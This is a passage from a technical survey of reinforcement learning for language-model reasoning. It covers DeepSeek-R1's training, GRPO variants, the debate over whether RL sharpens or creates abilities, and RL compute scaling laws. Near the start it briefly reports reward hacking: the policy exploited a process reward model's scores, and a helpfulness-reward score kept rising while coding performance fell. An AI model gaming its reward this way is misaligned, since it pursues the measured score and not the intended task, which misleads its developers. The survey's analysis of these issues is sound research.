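The process reward model, which scores each step of a response, was one of two methods that had looked promising for search at test time but did not work well in training. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was right. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model's scores. The team still considers process reward models useful for ranking finished responses or guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

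The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero had used for board games. The program divided answers into parts, used a value model to guide its search through possible continuations, then trained both the language model and the value model on what it found. But text allows far more continuations than chess. Limiting how many the search could explore at each step left it stuck among poor answers, and the value model was too hard to train well enough for repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving results. Search still helped at test time when the value model was trained in advance.

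When the developers trained on the learned helpfulness model's score, the score kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so they confined preference rewards to the last 400 steps. According to the survey, these rewards also came late because they became practical only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

Early runs on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, also failed. The models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve. DeepSeek succeeded only after it moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that the method depends heavily on the base model's capacity.

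### What R1 changed

Before these models, reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant adjusting an assistant to human preferences while keeping it close to the original model. Researchers working on reasoning had put much of their effort into labelling steps and guiding search. R1-Zero showed that a strong base model could learn to reason at length and effectively from rewards for final answers alone, with no examples of such reasoning in post-training and a KL penalty that hardly restrained it. DeepSeek's developers concluded that the important ingredients were hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

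The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less. On MATH, DeepSeek found that PPO did much worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, a parameter that controls how much the advantage relies on the value function's intermediate predictions. With λ = 1, where the final outcome counts in full, PPO nearly matched GRPO. Lambert notes that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication from February 2025, used ordinary PPO with this setting and no KL penalty.

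Lambert thinks that base models were not good enough before about 2024. The tools for keeping training stable had also improved, and mathematics and code offered rewards that were harder to exploit than a reward model. The failures with DeepSeek's smaller models support the first reason. Guo and colleagues write that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", so their result does not settle whether reinforcement learning created an ability or made an existing one reliable.

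### What the base model had already seen

In the expanded report it later published in *Nature*, DeepSeek was more cautious about its starting point, the base model V3-Base. The model had trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which included many written-out reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues suggest that it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to identify and strengthen. They also found that some pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had not included these answers deliberately, but V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

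The word count supports the same conclusion, because a five- to sevenfold increase means that reflective words were already present when training began. Such words can occur without leading to a useful correction, so their presence does not show that the base model could check its own work. But it does make the paper's term "emergence" seem too strong if readers take it to mean that reflection came from nothing.

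To test whether the model had picked up o1's style from the web, the developers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The gain therefore did not require traces from a reasoning model. Ordinary worked solutions may have contributed, since a model specialised in mathematics would have seen many of them. The result also shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough, so DeepSeek's earlier small models probably failed partly because of their training data. Lambert cites a similar finding from Xiaomi's MiMo, that the share of mathematics and code in the data used before post-training limits how much reinforcement learning can improve a model.

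The revised report puts the training cost at $294,000, assuming each GPU rents for $2 an hour. This covers R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data, but not the pre-training of V3-Base, which produced the abilities that the later stages built on.

### Biases of GRPO and their fixes

GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens of each response, one of several choices that later developers changed. With an advantage of −0.58, each token in a wrong response of 100 tokens receives −0.0058, while each token in one of 1,000 receives only −0.00058. Long wrong responses therefore lose less probability per token than short ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias by averaging over all tokens in the batch. Traces may have grown because of the bias rather than because longer reasoning helped, at least in runs that used the original formula. The formula printed for R1 treats each response as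 a unit and doesn't average over its tokens, so it is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly all samples get right or nearly all get wrong. The division doubles the advantages when four of eight responses are right and triples them when only one is. Some later models, including MiMo and Mistral's Magistral, normalise over the whole batch so that a few very easy or very hard questions do not dominate. The division also affects which policy GRPO converges to.

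Groups without any signal waste computation, so many developers sample answers to each question in advance and keep the questions that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute dropped groups with identical outcomes during training and drew new ones until the batch was full. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. During training, Moonshot adjusted the difficulty of the questions as the model improved and left out those that had become useless. It also raised the limit on response length in steps, to encourage long traces on hard problems without rambling on easy ones. Accuracy and response length grew together, as they had for R1-Zero. Moonshot published a detailed report on k1.5 but not its weights.

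Clipping also affects tokens unevenly. At PPO's typical limit of ε = 0.2, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 before the objective stops rewarding the change, but a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. This slows the spread of unusual steps that happen to work. DAPO, another variant, sets a higher upper limit. DeepSeek had already used ε = 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value before clipping applies and makes the lower limit negative, so it never applies. A low value had cut off the gradient for too many tokens, though a high one could make training unstable. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps every token in the update and limits only the weight each one receives. According to Lambert, a later study of several such objectives chose CISPO as the best.

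Many developers dropped the KL penalty for mathematics, since a verifier is harder to over-optimise than a reward model. Lambert reports that developers have begun to use the penalty again when training on long tasks with many steps, where samples often come from an older version of the policy and training is less stable.

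## Does reinforcement learning add abilities? The dispute since April 2025

DeepSeek's results did not settle whether reinforcement learning had made R1-Zero more likely to give correct responses that it could already produce (sharpening) or able to solve problems that it could not solve before within any realistic number of samples (discovery). Either effect would raise a model's score on a single attempt.

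In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RL training only sharpens abilities the base model already has. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models usually solved more problems.

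### The pass@k experiment

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had released. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained by RLVR directly from the base model. For code and visual problems, they started from models that already had some fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning directly from a base model is unstable on those tasks. Base and trained models got the same prompts, without worked examples.

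The trained models scored higher with one sample (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained ones on code and visual problems as k increased.

A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 then rises from 0.05 to 0.45, while pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.5.

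Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
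| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while coverage hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 on the test problems and lowered coverage by several points. Even these data don't quite support the claim that base models always win at large k. After 150 steps, GRPO was a point ahead of the base model on MATH-500, and one of the five other algorithms tested, Reinforce++, was about half a point ahead on all three sets of problems. The choice of algorithm made little difference overall. For all six, the trained model's pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

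Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

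By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model reasoning patterns it lacked, whereas RLVR only selects among patterns the model already has.

### What a large k measures

At large k, a model can score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing easily guessed problems, they found valid traces for 5 of 6 problems for the base model, leaving out one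 unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing alone therefore does not explain the result, and it explains even less for code, where a program must pass every test.

The standard for a valid trace was not strict, however. Yue and colleagues print two base-model traces as correct, and one of them, about residents who own various items, has two errors in its final calculation. It uses 1,924 for a sum that is 2,024, and 805 instead of 905, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. Earlier in the same trace, the model gets a negative number, identifies it as impossible and tries again, so the base model could already do some checking of its own.

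Their claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model rests partly on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. They sampled 16 responses from the trained model to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model gave these responses low perplexity, as it did its own more typical responses. Two problems are a small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step. If one crucial token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the whole response is 500 times less likely, but its perplexity is only 0.6% higher.

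The limit of the base model's range is also hard to define. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited samples it would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is a practical number to draw. That ability is useful to someone who has an exact checker, but a solution that turns up once in 500 attempts is of almost no use to someone who needs one answer and cannot check it. For that person, raising the rate to one in two is most of what matters. Pass@256 also doesn't cleanly separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't. If training lowers a problem's success rate from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%, although the model can still solve it.

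Under a KL penalty, the optimum of the RLVR objective makes right answers more likely on every training question that the model can solve at all, so the loss of coverage must come from how training proceeds. In these runs the model wrote only eight responses per question, so a rare correct approach was usually missing from the group. Raising the probability of the approaches in the group leaves less for the missing one. Sampling 32 responses instead of eight improved coverage slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap.

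### Gains without good rewards, or without training

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model can already do, an accurate reward may not be essential. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. Qwen2.5-Math models improved considerably on MATH-500 even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards.

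A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. If it is independent of the response, every response has an average advantage of zero, so the expected policy gradient is zero before clipping. A consistent gain must then come from the training procedure. Clipping, for example, limits likely and unlikely tokens differently and can strengthen habits the model already has. The Qwen models already had a useful habit of reasoning by writing code.

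This result is a reason for caution about benchmark gains on Qwen models, which also made up most of the models Yue and colleagues tested. It doesn't show that models learn nothing from correct rewards, since a reward can matter for one model and not for another.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did without training altogether. They sampled whole responses from the base model in proportion to

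p(y)^α, with α greater than 1

which makes likely responses likelier still. Nobody can compute the normalising sum, so their program repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects the new version according to the probability of the whole. On several tests, the base model's single-attempt accuracy came close to that of GRPO or exceeded it, at the price of much more computation per answer.

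Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the distribution for each token separately. Suppose a model starts its response with "X" 60% of the time and "Y" 40% of the time. After "X", ten continuations are equally likely, and after "Y" there is only one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model starts with "Y" 31% of the time. With α = 2 applied to whole responses, it starts with "Y" 82% of the time, because the single response that starts with "Y" has an original probability of 40%, while the ten that start with "X" have 6% each.

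The method uses no verifier, so it supports the view that much of the gain from RLVR is already present in the base model's probabilities. The method works only if right responses tend to be more likely than wrong ones. If we treat each row in the toy model of "What is 17 × 24?" as a single response, α = 2 would lower the chance of a right answer from 0.20 to 0.08.

A small test also found sharpening. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, using 30 mathematics problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed. The test cost about three dollars, and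 Verma cancelled a longer training run because of it.

That decision was reasonable for one project, but the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. A difference of one problem in 30 could easily be chance, and a run that improves pass@1 by only two points has not changed the model much. Verma calls the finding decisive only for that set-up and notes that longer recipes with more varied tasks remained untested.

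### Longer training and better-chosen problems

The best-known of those longer recipes is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. They reported higher pass@k over a wide range of k, including on some tasks that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and some of the tasks were logic puzzles, which it had probably seen much less often than mathematics. The starting model was already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the results are evidence about extending a small reasoning model, not about what a base model can learn.

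In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the problem that GRPO gets no signal from a question when every sample is wrong. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 responses to every training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve in 256. Have a stronger model write worked solutions to these 20, and fine-tune on them.
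3. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but with enough successes to learn from.

After three rounds, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the five starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

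The worked examples came from a teacher, so these gains are not evidence that reinforcement learning discovers solutions on its own. Some of the baseline numbers are also odd. An 8-billion-parameter starting model distilled from a later version of R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, whereas DeepSeek's smallest distilled model had scored 28.9% with one. A tight limit on response length could produce such low scores, and training could then raise them by teaching the model to finish within the limit. The paper also reports 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its own pass@256 percentages imply only 53. The direction of the result is fairly consistent across models, but its size is uncertain.

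Some results in the same table count against the strict sharpening view. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR without a teacher raised pass@256 from 23.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average change of −0.5 points therefore combines large gains and large losses.

Nobody outside the developer can check what a commercial model's pre-training covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead uses synthetic problems built from known elementary operations. This let the researchers control which operations and combinations the model saw at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement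 and the training problems were at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but still within reach. The model could carry its reasoning over to a new kind of setting only if it had had a little exposure to that setting in pre-training. With the same amount of computation, adding mid-training gave better results than reinforcement learning alone.

These conditions could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since no discovery would show up in tests on problems that are too easy or far too hard. However, the finding comes from an artificial setting where every problem combines known parts.

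When a problem combines many steps, whether training sharpens an existing ability or adds a new one also depends on whether we look at the individual steps or the whole problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time. Training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but a practically unsolvable problem is now solvable within a few attempts.

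### The chess study

In July 2026, a chess experiment showed in the most detail so far how reinforcement learning affects individual decisions. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose chess because a program can list every legal move and each puzzle has one best move at every turn. They could also vary the amount of pre-training.

They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and used four tokens per move. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers sampled continuations from a pre-trained model, arranged them as a tree and wrote it out as a reasoning trace, followed by the solution. The models therefore reasoned in chess moves, without natural language. Finally, the researchers used GRPO to train the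 models on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The test set had 1,480 puzzles in five levels of difficulty.

Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model in this part of the study, which had 20 million parameters, but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for the larger ones. More pre-training often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount of computation for reinforcement learning. Up to this point, the results match those of Yue and colleagues.

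The researchers then compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 sampled traces per puzzle. They distinguished three main kinds of change:

| Change | What happens to the correct move | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification of the correct move | It is already among the model's top three and gains probability | Easy puzzles |
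| Tail discovery | It starts with a probability below 0.05 and enters the top three | Harder puzzles |
| Amplification of a wrong move | It stays outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move gains | Harder puzzles |

The last two changes work against each other, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly moved even though the model was finding moves it had almost never chosen before. Shen and colleagues also tested whether the trained policy was simply the earlier policy raised to a power, as in Karan and Du's method. The policy did become sharper on average, but the best-fitting power varied so much between positions that a single value described the change only moderately well.

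The term "tail discovery" overstates what the test can show. A move with a probability of 0.04 would almost certainly appear at least once in 128 samples, so many of these cases count as sharpening under the stricter definition of discovery. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, and a move that is rare there may have been more common after pre-training. But a puzzle often requires several correct moves in a row. If each of four moves has a probability of 0.04, the model will play all four in about 2.6 of every million attempts. If training brings each of them into the top three at its step, the model has a realistic chance of solving the puzzle.

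After reinforcement learning, the models also considered more and better alternatives at each point in their traces, but they did not look further ahead. They still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

### Predicting the result from pre-training

The chess study also produced a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources spent. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, from checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training, and fitted

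R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that computation. The first term is the score when C equals C₀, and every tenfold increase in C adds g to R.

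Pre-training loss predicted the final score very well. At 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the two was −0.99, so models with lower loss almost always scored higher. At 10¹⁶ operations it was −0.93. The score before reinforcement learning followed the loss less closely. Models with more pre-training also improved faster, since the slope g rose with the logarithm of T (correlation 0.84) and slightly with N.

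The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grew as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These numbers apply to chess and to pass@1. The formula is also only a local approximation, because it has no upper limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The slopes already shrank on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered.

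To check their results outside chess, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with lower pre-training loss reached higher final accuracy, and those with longer pre-training improved faster. They tested only this scaling pattern, not whether rare correct steps become common in text as they do in chess.

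The scaling law fits the view that a model's starting point largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. It is consistent with both sharpening and discovery, because a better-trained model could have more existing solutions to sharpen or a better basis for finding new ones.

### Elicitation, creation and accessible support

Part of the dispute is about words. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to settle it by defining a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours inside this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

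Their mathematics starts from a quantity that they call free energy, by analogy with physics:

F(q) = E_q[E(y)] + β KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model, q the model after training, and E(y) an energy that is low for desirable responses. With the energy set to minus the reward, this is the penalised objective of RLHF with its sign reversed, so it has the same optimum, q\*. For two responses a and b, that optimum implies

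log [q\*(a) / q\*(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

The formula shows how a gradual change in training can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose the right response has a probability of 0.001 under the base model, a common wrong one has 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The right response is then 0.3 times as likely as the wrong one at β = 0.2, and 44 times as likely at β = 0.1.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme if the energy is −β log [p_demo(y) / p₀(y)], where p_demo is the distribution of the example responses. Li and Liu use this to argue that the usual contrast between imitation and discovery is misleading. What matters is where the candidate responses come from. Fine-tuning on the output of a search or of a stronger model can enlarge the accessible set, and reinforcement learning close to a reference model may only reweight it. They distinguish four situations:

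| Situation | The base model | What post-training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by demonstrations | Already produces the behaviour often | Make it stable |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within a realistic number of samples | Make it common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Rarely keeps up the chain of unlikely steps that leads to it | Reach it through search, rewards for single steps, tools or interaction |
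| Unsupported | Offers nothing to build on | Nothing, without new information |

Under this scheme, RL gains on AIME problems that a base model solves once in several hundred attempts count as tail reweighting. Gains from curriculum RL count partly as creation, because a teacher supplied new solutions.

Li and Liu's equation describes elicitation and creation equally well, because almost any change to the model can be made to fit it. For supervised fine-tuning, they choose the energy so that the optimum equals the example distribution. The distinction depends entirely on accessible support, which they acknowledge has no unique measure. Whether a response that appears once in 10,000 samples is accessible depends on the sampling budget. The proposal is still useful as a standard for claims that training created an ability. Anyone making such a claim should state the budget within which the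 earlier model failed and what the new training added besides a reward.

### Agents and the sharpening tax

Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might learn new abilities if they interacted with an environment over many turns. Base models also seem less likely to be capable of such tasks already, since ordinary web text contains few records of tool use. In October 2026, Oh, Zeng and colleagues tested base models on three sets of these tasks in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, a study from Meta and several universities. In one set, WebShop, a model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description.

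They compared 14 base models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families with the post-trained versions that the developers had released. They gave the base models a simple harness with a system prompt and a program that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. On BFCL, a test of calling functions over several turns, the harness raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49%. Much of the apparent lack of ability was trouble with the format. The same harness made the post-trained models perform worse, so those models were run with each test's standard set-up.

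The post-trained models were far better with one attempt. With 128, the base models overtook them in most cases. Each WebShop task fell into one of three groups according to its results over 128 attempts. For the largest Gemma model, the shares were:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

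Post-training made the model much more consistent, both when it failed and when it succeeded. The curves crossed sooner for larger models. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model still trailed its post-trained version even at 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter model overtook its post-trained version after about three.

To reduce such curves to one number, Oh and colleagues define

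S(K) = the average of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), for k from 1 to K − 1

S measures how much a model gains from repeated attempts, relative to its failure rate on the first. The sharpening tax is S for the base model minus S for the post-trained one. At K = 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test.

The tax can be positive even when post-training improves coverage. Suppose a base model solves each task half the time, and a post-trained model always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. With two attempts, the base model has a pass@2 of 0.75 and S = 0.5, and the post-trained model has a pass@2 of 0.80 and S = 0. The tax is 0.5, although pass@2 has risen. The full pass@k curves are therefore better evidence of lost coverage than the tax.

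The study also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the loss, because the released models had been through several kinds of post-training and their long reasoning traces were turned off in the main comparison. In separate experiments, however, reinforcement learning on a single task also reduced coverage. Oh and colleagues reduced this loss by using a higher sampling temperature for hard tasks and a lower one for easy tasks. This improved both accuracy and coverage compared with a fixed temperature, so at least part of the loss comes from how the training samples are drawn.

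### What the sides now agree on

Both sides accept that RLVR makes models much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, and that this gain alone does not show a new ability. They also agree that ordinary RLVR often leaves coverage at large k unchanged or lowers it. Even the papers with the most optimistic titles treat this lack of improvement as the problem to solve. Both sides therefore agree that showing RLVR added an ability requires comparing the trained model with many samples from the starting model.

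Researchers also broadly agree on what reinforcement learning would need to discover new abilities. The studies that report wider coverage use longer training on varied tasks, problems near the limit of the model's ability, or solutions from a teacher. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and call for better exploration and continued scaling.

The remaining disagreement is about how far reinforcement learning can go without a teacher. No published experiment has taken a large model with fully known pre-training data through a very long run and sampled it enough before and after to distinguish rare solutions from absent ones. The chess study comes closest, applying reinforcement learning to models of up to 680 million parameters. The largest commercial runs are much longer than any of these experiments, but their developers do not release the base models needed for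 a comparison.

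## Dividing compute between training and answering, 2025 to 2026

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering users. Ideally, the last GPU-hour used for each would bring the same improvement, but finding that balance requires predicting how much more computation would help in each case. Developers could already predict how pre-training loss falls with more computation, but until late 2025 they had no comparable method for reinforcement learning.

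### A sigmoid law for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed such a method after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, 16 times each. The average share of right answers, R, followed

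R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 20% of its total gain at half of C_mid and 80% at twice C_mid.

An S-shaped curve is plausible because policy-gradient training improves a model slowly when there are few right answers to reinforce or few wrong ones to correct. In the simplest case, where one parameter sets the probability p of a right answer, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, and 0.25 at p = 0.5.

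To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 possible midpoints, found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. Three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, uses CISPO, the variant that limits each token's weight, along with several other known techniques. Some of its fitted values were:

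| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer responses and bigger batches slowed training at first but raised the performance ceiling. After 3,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 58% of its total gain and the long-response run only 8%, according to the fitted curves. A developer comparing them at that point would have chosen the standard run, despite its lower ceiling. The larger model beat the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, so investing more computation in a better starting model can reduce the amount needed later.

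### Why a short run hides the ceiling

When C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

R(C) − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) · (C / C_mid)ᴮ

In this range, a run with a high ceiling and a late midpoint scores almost the same as a run with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. The table compares two invented runs, both with B = 2. One can gain at most 30 points and reaches its midpoint at 2,500 GPU-hours. The other can gain at most 60 points and reaches its midpoint at about 3,540 GPU-hours.

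| GPU-hours | Gain with a 30-point limit | Gain with a 60-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 2,500 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

At 1,000 GPU-hours the runs are only 0.3 points apart. Real runs are even harder to judge this early, because scores rise almost in a straight line before they start to follow the curve. Khatri and colleagues therefore left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting the curve.

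Their best-known test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, with a ceiling of 0.645, closely predicted the second half. But based on the fitted values in the first table, the model had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and made only about five percentage points more of that gain by the end. The test shows that a stable run keeps following the fitted curve as it levels off. Predicting the ceiling from the steep part of the curve would be much harder.

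The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula used. Researchers usually fit pre-training results with a power law, here R = A − D/Cᴮ, and the sigmoid takes this form when C is far above C_mid. A power law fitted to the long run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean a model that never makes a mistake. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 for both ranges.

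A is also estimated for a whole recipe, so it gives little information about any one ingredient. For example, the program that generates responses and the program that updates the weights compute slightly different token probabilities, which disturbs the ratios in the training objective. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision to reduce this mismatch raised the estimated ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing this fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model made little difference. Many of the early comparisons lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so their ceilings were extrapolated from curves that were still rising.

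A straight line can fit about as well as the sigmoid over a limited range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

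Cheng and colleagues also explain why both formulas fit. In a simplified model where training mainly shifts probability between reasoning strategies, they prove that either formula stays close to the true curve over a short enough range, with an error that grows as the square of the range. A good fit over such a range is therefore weak evidence for either formula. Microsoft AI (2026) reports long log-linear gains from reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1, and the chess study also reports a log-linear law, but for the same reason neither result shows where a ceiling lies.

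### The growing share of reinforcement learning

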